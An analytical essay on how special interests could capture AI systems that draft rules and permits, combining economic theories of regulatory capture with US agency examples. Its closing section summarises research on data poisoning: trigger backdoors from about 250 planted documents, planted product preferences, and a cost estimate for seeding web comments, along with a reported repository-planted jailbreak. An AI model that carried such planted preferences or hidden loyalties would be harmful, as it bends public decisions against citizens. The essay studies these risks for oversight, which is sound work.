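# How special interests could capture an AI system that holds administrative power

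## What capture is, and where AI systems hold administrative power

Regulatory capture occurs when a narrow interest bends public decisions in its own favour. The textbook case is an agency that regulates an industry and, over the years, comes to serve it. The economist George Stigler, who gave the idea its best-known form, wrote in 1971 that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). Stigler was writing about human officials, but governments now give parts of the same work to AI systems, especially large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it. A company that wants a lenient rule or a quick permit may then have less reason to court the official and more reason to court whoever builds the system.

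### Definition and standard of proof

Ernesto Dal Bó, also an economist, set out two readings of "capture" in a 2006 literature review. On the narrow reading, capture happens when regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies meant to control them. On the broad reading, it happens whenever special interests affect what the state does, including its taxes, monetary policy and laws. A special interest is a firm, industry, faction or person with a concentrated stake in how decisions come out. The broad reading fits AI systems better, since they handle benefit claims and contracts as well as regulation. But it also covers most of ordinary politics, such as a farmers' union persuading a ministry with good evidence.

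*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, defines capture more strictly. Regulation is captured when the regulated industry, by intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns its wording or application away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Combining this requirement of intent with Dal Bó's wider range of interests and decisions gives a definition that extends beyond regulation. Capture occurs when a narrow interest, by intent and action, repeatedly directs public decisions away from the public interest and towards its own.

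Carpenter and Moss thought that people diagnosed capture too easily, often from little more than a decision the industry liked. Their standard of proof has three parts. First, the accuser must state a benchmark for the public interest, which others can dispute. For a factory permit, this might be the emission limit that the statute and the health evidence support. Second, the accuser must show that decisions moved away from the benchmark and towards what the special interest wanted. Third, the accuser must show that the special interest intended this shift and worked to bring it about, effectively enough to plausibly account for a good part of it.

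An AI system should make the shift easier to show. An investigator with access to the model can give it the same application a thousand times with only the company's name changed and compare the results, which nobody can do with a human official. The repetition matters because a model's answers vary by chance from one run to the next. Intent will probably be harder to show. Lobbying an official leaves evidence such as meetings, gifts and job offers, but someone who tampered with a model's training text may have done it years before the decision, in a file that nobody kept.

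Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with an entirely new system of regulation. Under weak capture, the special interest reduces the benefit of regulation but doesn't eliminate it. The distinction applies fairly directly to AI systems, since an agency should switch off a strongly captured system, but a weakly captured one may be worth repairing.

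Much writing on AI and capture is about AI companies capturing the rules that govern AI, rather than special interests capturing an AI system. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* The routes of influence that came up most were agenda-setting (15 interviews), advocacy (13), academic capture (10) and information management (9). These routes all work by influencing people, so the list needs to be redone for an AI decision-maker, which doesn't attend conferences or seek jobs.

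### Four things that resemble capture

Bribery is one means of capture. A single permit bought with a bribe is corruption but not capture, because capture involves repeated favoritism. Much capture involves no crime. Although an AI model cannot pocket money, a special interest could bribe an engineer who has access to it.

Accidental bias differs from capture because no firm set out to cause it. Suppose a model learns from old permit files in which large firms, with better consultants, usually won. It may go on favouring large firms, and its decisions may depart badly from the benchmark. This becomes capture if the firms notice the bias and work to keep it, for instance by paying for tests that won't detect it.

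An AI system might also pursue goals that nobody chose, which researchers call misalignment. This harms the public too, but it need not benefit any special interest. From outside, misalignment can look much like a hidden loyalty, where someone has deliberately made a model favour a particular person or organisation without disclosing it. Only the hidden loyalty can amount to capture, because it is deliberate.

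Lawful direction by elected officials is the hardest to distinguish from capture. If a government campaigned on more drilling and tells its agency to approve more wells, it is exercising lawful direction, even if oil companies welcome the result. In the United States, the scope for such direction grew on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. As Caputo (2026) recounts in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the ruling ended a ninety-year settlement under which Congress could protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president.

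SweetREX, a tool for cutting regulations, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a system has been captured. Associates of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, built it inside the housing department. Skerry, in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, opposes the tool and complains that the government has disclosed little about its development. Deregulation is the administration's declared policy, so serving it does not make the tool captured. The tool would be captured if a trade association had quietly chosen which rules it looks for, but without disclosure an outsider can't tell whether that happened.

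### Where AI already does administrative work

Administrators make rules, decide individual cases, award contracts, and inspect and enforce. AI has some part in all of this work. In rulemaking, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to classify each public comment on a proposal as supportive, opposed or neutral, according to a Bloomberg story excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the paperwork, as Ascher (2026) notes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*.

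Governments use AI in individual cases, contracting and enforcement. The Department of Veterans Affairs lists 367 AI systems, some of which help process benefits (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*), and in Medicare's WISeR programme private companies use AI to review requests for treatment. The Trump administration reportedly used AI to review agency agreements that it considered nonessential (Ascher, *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*), and Albania has given an AI system, Diella, the title of minister and responsibility for public tenders. Of the three areas, enforcement has the longest history of AI use. In 2016, the Food and Drug Administration used AI to search reports of adverse drug reactions for unnoticed links (Skerry).

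How much power an AI system holds depends on how involved it is in the decision. A system that advises gives an official a score, summary or recommendation, and the official writes the decision. A system that drafts writes the decision for an official to edit and sign. A system can also decide subject to review, which means its decisions take effect unless a person steps in. If it decides alone, nobody checks its decisions unless someone appeals.

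In practice, these degrees overlap. Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, warns that officials may rubber-stamp drafts, partly through "automation bias", the tendency to defer to a machine because it sounds sure of itself. He proposes that an agency generate only as much text as its staff can properly check, which requires having enough staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Agriculture Department considers such human oversight untenable because of cuts. Even a system that only advises can settle a matter. If it summarises 50,000 comments and leaves out the one that would have changed the decision, officials may have to reread the comments to notice. An AI administrator is therefore any AI system whose output settles, or in practice largely settles, a decision of a public authority, even if the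 system does not formally make that decision.

The fullest public count of such systems is the US federal inventory of AI uses, which Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* traces to a 2020 executive order. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses, up 105% from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Caputo reports that 445 of them, about one in eight, are "high-impact". The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), whose AI policy follows the government-wide definition, treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on areas such as civil rights, access to government services or public safety.

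The totals can both overstate and understate how much agencies use AI. Most of the listed uses are still pilots or have yet to start, according to FedScoop, and Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told it that the growth probably came from a mixture of better reporting, real new uses and NASA. But *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), lets agencies certify some uses of off-the-shelf commercial software in bulk instead of listing each one, unless they are high-impact. An official's daily drafting in a commercial chatbot may therefore never appear as an entry. The totals also don't show how many decisions AI affects, since one entry may be a tool that transcribes meetings and another a system that touches a million claims.

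The high-impact label also constrains agencies less than it appears to, because they apply it themselves. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category that requires closer risk management. The U.S. Department of Transportation, in a policy dated the same month, includes hiring and non-selection on its high-impact list. The two positions can be reconciled if a tool that only supports an evaluation is not a principal basis for the decision. But when reviewers are hurried, it is hard to know whether the tool only supports their evaluation.

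### The plan to draft transport rules with Gemini

The most ambitious known plan of this kind came from the same department, whose rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. ProPublica revealed the plan in January 2026, using department records and interviews with six staff members. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Google's Gemini model could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He typed in a topic an audience member had suggested, and Gemini produced what looked like a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces a planned rule. One staff member recalled that the legal text seemed to be missing.

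Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days, and thought Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes for its part. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft one unpublished aviation rule. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, which may leave fewer people to check the drafts. The plan's scale may be overstated, since one senior technology official in the administration called the department's claim to lead the way "very much a marketing thing".

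There seems to be no public account of whether the department has since gone ahead, dropped the idea or carried on quietly. According to the Bloomberg story that SEJ excerpted in August 2026, the department has AI agents sort public comments and detect their sentiment, which is a narrower use. The department's AI policy is dated 26 August 2026, though its effective date still reads "July XX", and it does not mention the Gemini plan. It requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate any AI results that go into a final action document. Prompts and outputs are destroyed after seven days, but staff must first move any official records into a proper filing system.

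Outsiders would struggle to tell whether AI wrote a regulation. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), administrative law scholar Bridget Dooling writes that US agencies are using AI to write regulations without acknowledging it in specific rulemakings, and that they can do so undetected. A rule written largely by Gemini could therefore already be in force.

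### One permit, from training data to final letter

Permits show the people behind an AI decision better than rules do, because each permit decision ends in a letter to a named applicant. Federal environmental agencies already use AI in permitting, but *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns* (Rodriguez, 2025) reports that attorneys said they had trouble learning why, how and when. The example here is therefore invented. A cement works applies to enlarge its kiln, and the agency's AI system drafts the decision. The stages of the example roughly follow the questions that Ascher's organisation asked the personnel office about one of its proposed rules: which product it used, how it bought the product, whether anyone adapted it, and what data, prompts and outside help were involved.

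Influence on the model starts years earlier, with its training data, the text and records it learns from. Engineers, academics, campaigners and cement trade associations wrote what the model learned about kiln dust. Staff at the AI developer chose which material to keep. They, and contractors who rate sample answers, also shaped how readily the model gives an obliging answer rather than a cautious one.

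The agency's contracting officers then wrote a specification, picked a vendor (the company that builds, adapts or supplies the system) and decided how to pay it. The vendor fine-tuned the model, training the finished model further for the task, on 10,000 old permit files. Someone at the agency selected the files, and consultants for past applicants had written much of their contents. Somebody else wrote the evaluation, the test used to decide whether the system is good enough, which consists of sample cases, right answers and a pass mark. If no sample case had a kiln next to a school, nobody learned from the evaluation how the system treats such a case.

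Next, the operator wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before it sees any case. The operator is the body that runs the system day to day, which here is the agency's permit office but could be a contractor. One line of the prompt might tell the model to treat missing dust measurements as something to fix later rather than as grounds for refusal. A political appointee may have asked for that line, and it applies to every applicant.

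The cement works enters the process only at this point. Its consultants write the application and the pollution modelling, and neighbours send objections. The AI model processes these along with any past decisions a search tool retrieves, then drafts findings and a letter. A permit engineer with forty drafts to clear that day reads them, a supervisor signs, and the letter goes out. If the neighbours appeal, the person who hears the appeal will see the letter and the file, but perhaps not the system prompt. A month later the vendor updates the model, and the same application might get a different decision.

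When human staff handled permits like this one, most of the people who could influence the decision worked in the building or had to come to it. Now many of them work at the vendor or further up the supply chain, and the changes they make affect every permit at once. Caputo uses the term "responsibility scrutability" for whether outsiders can identify the official or institution responsible for an action. The signature on the cement works' letter identifies a supervisor who may have had little to do with the result.

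An interest could change what this system decides through five channels. It can plant or multiply text in the training data, and the documents it submits in a case can work in a similar way when the system decides. Whoever has access to fine-tune the model can build in a preference, openly or as a hidden loyalty. Whoever designs or funds the evaluation can determine which faults anyone will find. An interest can also use procurement to influence which vendor wins the work and what the contract rewards. Operator control is the most direct channel, because a single sentence in the standing instructions can change the outcome of every later case.

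## What economic theories of capture predict when the official is a machine

Economists and lawyers have several explanations for capture, each based on something that human officials want, fear or lack. An official may want a job in the industry, fear a smear campaign, or lack the time to read a 5,000-page submission. A language model has no salary or career, so several of these explanations apply to the people who build, buy, test and instruct it rather than directly to the model.

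### Concentrated stakes

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gave economists their standard account of why small groups so often beat large ones in politics. As *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) summarises it, members of a smaller group each have more at stake on any given issue, and so more reason to act. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) built its account of regulation on this reasoning. One of its examples was the quota system for imported oil, which Stigler estimated cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. Spread over about 200 million people, that came to some $25 each, too little for most of them to look into, whereas a refiner with a quota had a strong reason to defend it.

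Stigler argued that an industry obtains regulation from a political party in exchange for "the two things a party needs: votes and resources". The industry usually prefers protection from new competitors to a cash subsidy, because newcomers would soon claim a share of the cash. Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where trucks threatened the railroads less because railroad hauls were longer. Those factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter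 for six-wheel trucks.

In Stigler's theory, interest groups can capture regulation because politicians need votes and money. An AI system needs neither, but it doesn't replace the politician. In 1930s Texas, an AI system would have enforced the 7,000-pound limit on every truck, perhaps more strictly than any inspector. Carrigan and Coglianese fault Stigler's article for overstating how far business controls regulation and for treating legislators and agency staff as one. The distinction matters because AI is taking over work from agency staff while legislators still write the statutes. An interest group that can still buy a favourable statute doesn't need to tamper with the AI system that applies it.

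Sam Peltzman widened the theory in 1976. According to Laffont and Tirole, powerful consumer groups had emerged by then, and economists came to see officials as arbitrating among competing interests, not always in favour of business. Peltzman's official needs support from several sides, so if a price rise angers enough consumers, the next decision will move back in their favour. An AI system doesn't depend on anyone's support, so an outcry changes its decisions only if the operator rewrites its instructions. Until then, it keeps applying the balance of interests its builders gave it. This protects it from regular industry lobbying, but it also removes the check that consumer anger places on Peltzman's official.

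### The price of an honest report

In an article published in its final form in 1991, Laffont and Tirole worked out what it takes to keep an agency honest. Their model has a legislature, an agency and a regulated firm. The firm is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm is sure which. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof that the firm is efficient. It can then report the proof or pretend that it found none, but it can't forge proof. An efficient firm makes extra profit if the agency hides the proof, because a legislature that doesn't know the truth has to offer terms that an inefficient firm could accept.

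The agency will report honestly if

(1 + λ) × (s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ(e)

Here s₁ is the agency's income when it reports that the firm is efficient, and s₀ is its income when it reports finding nothing. Φ(e) is the extra profit that the firm keeps if the agency stays silent, and λ measures how wasteful bribery is. The firm has to spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency one dollar's worth of benefit, because it runs a legal risk, officials would rather have cash than the dinners it buys them, and doing favours for an industry conflicts with their sense of public service. To prevent bribery, the agency's reward for honesty, s₁ − s₀, must therefore be at least Φ(e)/(1 + λ), the largest benefit the firm could give it through bribes.

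Suppose silence is worth $1.2 million to the firm and λ is 0.5, so that each dollar reaching the official costs the firm $1.50. The official could then receive at most $800,000 from the firm, so the official must be paid at least $800,000 more for an honest report than for silence.

The legislature can also reduce the temptation by making the contract less demanding. An efficient firm that poses as an inefficient one can reach the same costs with less effort. The value of the effort it saves is Φ(e), where e is the cost-cutting effort that the contract draws from an inefficient firm. A less demanding contract lowers e, and so makes the saving smaller. Laffont and Tirole therefore predict that a legislature worried about capture will move towards cost-plus contracts, under which the government largely reimburses whatever the firm spends. No bribes are paid in their main model, but the public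 still pays to prevent them, through rewards for honest agencies and less demanding contracts. On this view, visible corruption is likely to be only a small part of the problem.

But the legislature can set the right reward only if it knows how corruptible its officials are. Auriol finds that when it doesn't, paying enough to deter the most dishonest officials costs too much, so some collusion remains.

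A language model has no income, so s₁ and s₀ do not exist for it, and an interest cannot pay it for silence. The condition has to hold instead for each person who could change the model's decisions, or notice a change and keep quiet. Those people include the vendor's engineers, the agency's contracting officers and whoever tests the system.

The condition is much harder to meet for engineers who can change the system. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each favourable decision is worth $1,000 to an interest and that λ is still 0.5. An official with 500 cases controls decisions worth $500,000, so a reward of about $333,000 would keep that official honest. An engineer whose change reaches 100,000 cases controls decisions worth $100 million, so the reward would have to be about $67 million. No agency would pay that. In any case, the vendor sets the engineer's salary, not the agency,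 and if the vendor is itself the special interest, it gains from the engineer's silence. It is more practical to make bribery harder, for instance by logging every change and requiring two people to approve it, or to limit how many cases one person's change can reach.

*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows that a firm may do better by bribing regulators with the prospect of a well-paid job than with a hidden payment, because everyone can see that the firm rewards lenient regulators. Engineers and procurement staff change jobs too, and few people would find it odd if a tester went to work for the company whose product had passed.

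Laffont and Tirole also found that an interest's power depends on the kind of influence it wants, as well as on its money. An interest has more power when it gains from keeping the legislature uninformed, because the agency in their model can hide information. In their example, a factory's pollution rises with its output. The firm wants the agency to keep its efficiency secret so that it can keep its extra profit. Local environmentalists also want secrecy, because an uninformed legislature settles for lower output. The stronger the environmentalists become, the more the firm earns, provided that the government can't shut it down. Rival lobbies therefore don't always cancel each other out.

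Laffont and Tirole's model suggests watching an AI administrator for omissions. A special interest would gain most from a system that overlooks a missing measurement or leaves an unfavorable study out of a summary, because the overseer never learns that anything was missing. A language model can also produce a fluent false finding, which the agency in Laffont and Tirole's model cannot do, so their model probably understates the danger.

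### Threats

Interest groups can influence an official with threats as well as bribes. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models policymakers who would choose good policies to win re-election, until "nasty" interest groups threaten them. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) combines bribes and threats in one model. Its title means "silver or lead", the choice that Colombian drug cartels gave to judges.

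In the 2006 model, an official gives in when b ≥ c − p, where b is the bribe, c is the cost of the corrupt act to the official in conscience, secrecy and risk, and p is the harm the group will inflict if the official refuses. If c is $50,000, a group that can't make threats must pay all of it, but a group that can threaten a lawsuit costing the official $30,000 need only pay $20,000.

Threats therefore make bribes smaller, which may help to explain why lobbying often involves so little money compared with what is at stake. They also bring in groups that could not have afforded to influence officials with bribes alone. And they worsen the quality of officials, because able people avoid jobs that expose them to threats. Dal Bó and colleagues describe how Colombia's FARC guerrillas demanded the resignation of 463 mayors in 2002. Within two months, 222 had resigned and two were dead. In safer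 countries the threat is more likely to be a lawsuit or a smear campaign. Banks in Argentina could easily sue the central bankers who regulated them. In 2002 the central bank's president asked for legal immunity, partly because distinguished professionals were reluctant to join its board, and he resigned after Congress refused.

A model has no use for a bribe and no reason to fear a threatened punishment. It may have something like an official's resistance to corruption, since developers train models to refuse improper requests, but anyone with fine-tuning access may be able to train that resistance away. Dal Bo and Di Tella's proposed remedies include making pressure more expensive and giving office-holders a job worth keeping. The second would not affect a model, though it might help the people around it resist pressure.

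Those people may be easier to threaten than a civil servant. A vendor can lose customers, and it may earn far more from the regulated industry than from the regulator. If the industry's largest firms let the vendor know they might take their business elsewhere, the threat costs them little and may break no law.

### Too much information, and borrowed ideas

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) argues that interests can gain control of an agency without bribes or threats by sending it more material than anyone can absorb. American administrative law doesn't regulate the flow of information into an agency. As Wagner explains in a shorter version of the article, some doctrines that courts developed to keep decisions in the open even give participants a reason to overwhelm the system. Residents' groups usually can't keep up with the resulting detail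 the way a trade association with a staff of engineers can.

This theory relies on limited human attention, and here an AI system has an advantage. It can process a 5,000-page submission, including the appendices, in minutes. But the trade association can use the same technology to write 50,000 pages, and an official still has to read whatever the system produces. Wagner complained that Congress and the courts had failed to require a filter. An AI administrator is a filter, so the person who configures it decides what gets through. If it were instructed to rank objections by how many people raised them, a point that only one toxicologist had noticed would rank near the bottom.

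Capture can also work through ideas. Engstrom (2013) contrasts the classic account, in which some groups organise more easily than others, with newer theories of "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which an industry gets regulators to think as it does. The legal scholar James Kwak, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's 2013 volume, traces cultural capture to identity, status and relationships. Regulators adopt the views of people who seem like them, whom they look up to, or whom they meet often. A bank supervisor who admires the bankers he or she supervises may come to share their view of risk without receiving anything from them.

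A model doesn't meet bankers or hope to impress them, so none of Kwak's mechanisms works on it. The result could still be the same, because a model learns its starting assumptions from text, and industries produce a lot of technical text. Cultural capture may even be easier with a machine. A human supervisor has schooling and experience from outside the industry, but on a narrow subject such as kiln dust, nearly all the text a model learned from may come from kiln operators and their consultants. Such a slant counts as capture only if an industry wrote or placed text to produce it.

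### What a bent decision costs

The largest difference between an official and a model is scale. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems are software and that their makers can replicate them without limit. The following example uses invented figures to show how this affects the price of capture.

A special interest wants favourable decisions from an agency that handles 100,000 cases a year. It bribes ten officials, who each handle 500 cases, and pays each of them $50,000. It therefore spends $500,000 to get 5,000 favourable decisions. Investigators have a 10% chance of catching each official, and when they catch one, the agency reverses all the decisions that official was bribed to make. The special interest can expect to keep 4,500 decisions, at about $111 each.

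The interest could instead spend $2 million on one change to a model that decides all 100,000 cases. If nobody finds the change, each corrupted decision costs $20. If investigators find it with probability d, and the agency then reverses every decision, the interest pays $20 ÷ (1 − d) for each decision it can expect to keep. Tampering with the model would cost as much as bribing the officials, $111 per decision, only if d were about 82%.

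The comparison depends on its assumptions, and changing some of them favours the model route even more. If one arrested official would expose the other nine, the whole bribery scheme survives only 35% of the time and each decision kept costs about $287. The model route would cost that much only if the chance of discovering the change reached 93%. If the agency finds the change halfway through the year but lets the earlier decisions stand, the interest still keeps 50,000 decisions at $40 each.

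Other changes would make bribing officials relatively cheaper. Ball notes that developers update their models almost weekly, and an update might undo the tampering. An interest that had to pay for the tampering six times in a year would spend $120 per decision, slightly more than on bribes. A heavy fine would also make tampering more expensive, because an interest that was discovered would lose money as well as decisions. With a $50 million fine and only a 20% chance of discovery, tampering would cost $150 per decision kept, although fines for bribery would raise the cost of bribing officials too.

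The number of cases matters most because the $2 million is a fixed cost. An interest with 5,000 cases would pay $400 per case, much more than bribery would cost. Even if nobody ever finds the change, the interest needs more than 18,000 cases before altering the model costs less than bribery, so an applicant who wants one permit couldn't justify it. Stigler noticed something similar in legislatures, where the cost of obtaining a law largely shuts out the smallest industries. On these figures, handing decisions to a model would reduce small favours to individual applicants and make capture cheaper for the largest interests. That prediction would change if altering a model cost only a few thousand dollars, because small firms could then afford it too.

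### The case that a machine resists capture

There is a serious argument, based largely on the theories above, that AI administrators would be harder to capture than people. Most of the usual forms of influence have no effect on a model. It can't take a job at the cement works, enjoy hospitality or be intimidated by a lawsuit, and it has no old school ties to an applicant's family. Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, has made much the same case for Diella.

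Using a machine as the official could have benefits beyond reducing bribery. In Laffont and Tirole's model, society pays to prevent bribery even when none occurs, because it rewards agencies for honesty and accepts contracts that give firms weaker incentives to cut costs. If the machine can't collude, the government can drop these precautions and strengthen the incentives. Dal Bó and colleagues also found that threats drive able people out of public office, a problem that wouldn't affect a machine.

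A model's consistency also makes capture easier to detect. A corrupt official can mishandle one file and handle the next 499 correctly, and a reviewer who samples ten files will probably miss it. Someone who wants a model to favour one firm has to build in a rule or tendency, which will usually recur in cases with similar facts and give investigators a pattern to look for. Investigators can also rerun old cases on a saved copy of the model, while an official asked about a decision from three years ago may have forgotten it or may lie.

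AI officials may also be easier to correct than human ones. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on earlier research to argue that algorithms are often, though not always, easier to explain and correct than people are. An engineer may be able to remove a known fault from an algorithm in a way that isn't possible with a human mind. A corrected model can then replace the faulty one everywhere in an afternoon, while changing the habits of an agency with thousands of staff can take years. Caputo also suggests that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings and its written reasoning could give stronger assurance than we now have about human agencies.

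This argument is probably right where clerks routinely take small payments to speed up a file. An applicant can't slip $50 to a model, and citizens who now pay for stamps and signatures would be better off.

### Where the influence goes instead

Capture, unlike petty bribery, has never depended on the front-line official. An interest that can't influence the decision-maker can look for someone who controls the decision-maker. An AI administrator has many such people behind it, including engineers with careers to consider, contracting officers who may be thinking about a job after retirement, and testing firms that want repeat business. Interests shift their efforts to these people, where each success is worth more and fewer members of the public are watching.

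The model's consistency makes capture harder to detect. When one official out of ten takes bribes, that official's approval rate may stand out, and an honest colleague may notice and complain. When a single model decides every case, there are no colleagues to compare it with or to raise a complaint. If someone has biased the model, the bias affects all of its decisions, so an auditor who compares one office with another will find nothing unusual and needs a benchmark from outside the system.

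A test that swaps the company names on an application won't expose a preference that depends on a detail the tester didn't think to vary, such as a kiln design that only one company uses. Ball observes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work and cannot reliably predict their outputs. Outsiders may also need the vendor's permission to run tests, and a vendor with something to hide has good reason to refuse.

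Easy correction has a similar drawback, since anyone with the access to repair a model in an afternoon could corrupt it just as quickly. Caputo doesn't treat explainability as sufficient either, and recommends limited delegation, a requirement to give reasons, public participation and review, much like what legislatures and courts already demand of human agencies.

So because a machine has no use for money, its individual decisions are protected from bribery by applicants, but there is little protection against an interest that can influence the people who build and manage it. How much protection remains depends on how hard each of the five channels is to use. Each channel roughly resembles a way that interests have long influenced human officials.

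| Channel | Closest human counterpart | Whom or what the interest must reach | What changes with a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | An official's education and professional culture; a flood of submissions in a single case | The text that the model learns from or reads | No personal contact is necessary, and the same text can shape every copy of the model |
| Fine-tuning access | Industry veterans who train new staff; an official on a secret retainer | Engineers and whoever selects the examples | One person's change can reach every case, and the model has no bank account to investigate |
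| Evaluation design | Entrance exams, performance reviews and inspections | Whoever writes, funds or marks the test | A fault that the test misses goes into every decision |
| Procurement | Lobbying over who becomes a commissioner and how the job pays | Contracting officers and the officials above them | The appointee is a company, which may also work for the regulated industry |
| Operator control | An order from a minister or a quiet call from a superior | Whoever can edit the standing instructions | One sentence applies to every applicant, and no junior official has to agree to carry it out |

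## Experiments on outside influence through training data and submitted documents

A special interest can try to influence the system through its training data, without contacting anyone at the vendor or the agency, by publishing text where an AI developer is likely to collect it. After training, it can also file documents that the system has to read when it decides a case.

Companies have long used similar tactics on human officials. A trade association might pay for favourable studies in the hope that toxicologists will have read them years before a permit application arrives. To win a single proceeding, it might send an agency more pages than its staff can absorb, the tactic Wagner described. Both tactics are easier to use on an AI system. A funded study usually needs a scientist willing to sign it and a journal willing to print it, but nobody has to approve a web page before a crawler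 (a program that copies web pages in bulk) picks it up. And even a paragraph on page 4,000 of a filing may affect a model's decision.

### How many planted documents it takes

Poisoning means planting text in training data to change how a model behaves. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using proportionally more text for the larger ones. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into that text. Each document contained ordinary prose, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would behave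 normally until the phrase appeared in its input, and then write nonsense. They trained 72 models in all, counting repeats and variations in the amount of clean text.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or word fragments, which was 0.00016% of the training text of a 13-billion-parameter model. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is according to a model, rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and the researchers counted any rise above 50 as success. They found the same pattern when they trained a model to switch from English to German on cue, and when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

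Almost anyone can afford to produce a few hundred documents, but a cement works that wants a permit needs more than a model that writes gibberish when it sees a trigger. It needs a model that gives missing dust measurements a little less weight in every application, whatever the wording, and still writes findings that a supervisor will sign. Souly and colleagues tested only simple responses to a trigger, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. They also did not put their poisoned models through the realistic fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. In their German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) adds that the earlier studies all measured what chatbots write, while a deployed system may also take actions.

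Poisoning has worked at least once outside the laboratory. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safety rules. This too was a narrow behaviour that a user had to trigger.

### From a trigger to a preference

A lasting preference for one company is much closer to what a special interest would want. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tried to create one in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of the training text with short dialogues in which an assistant always recommended the same product, such as HP printers over Epson ones. The models still favoured the planted product after being fine-tuned into chatbots, and no trigger was needed. A phrase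 planted to switch off safety training did not work after the same fine-tuning.

But 0.1% is a great deal of text, about a billion tokens for every trillion in the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an outsider could get that much in, using the comment sections of other people's websites. They simulated the process on stored pages so as not to spam real ones. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters that one open developer uses to remove poor material. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data:

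0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker who wanted 250 planted pages in the final data would therefore have to try about 190,000, which is feasible with automated posting. Advertisements were useless for this because the crawler doesn't extract the advertiser's text.

Graf and colleagues then trained small models on planted comments that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the increase in this rate, in percentage points, compared with a model trained on clean text.

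| Model size (parameters) | 0.001% planted, before fine-tuning | 0.001% planted, after | 0.1% planted, before | 0.1% planted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on examples unrelated to the companies removed most of the preference, and it removed more in the larger models. When the planted comments were written as normal prose, without question-and-answer labels, the largest model showed no preference after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues had found a more durable effect, possibly because they used different fine-tuning data. Neither team trained a model comparable to the commercial ones that agencies buy, so it is a guess that the trend towards resistance in larger models continues beyond 1.3 billion parameters.

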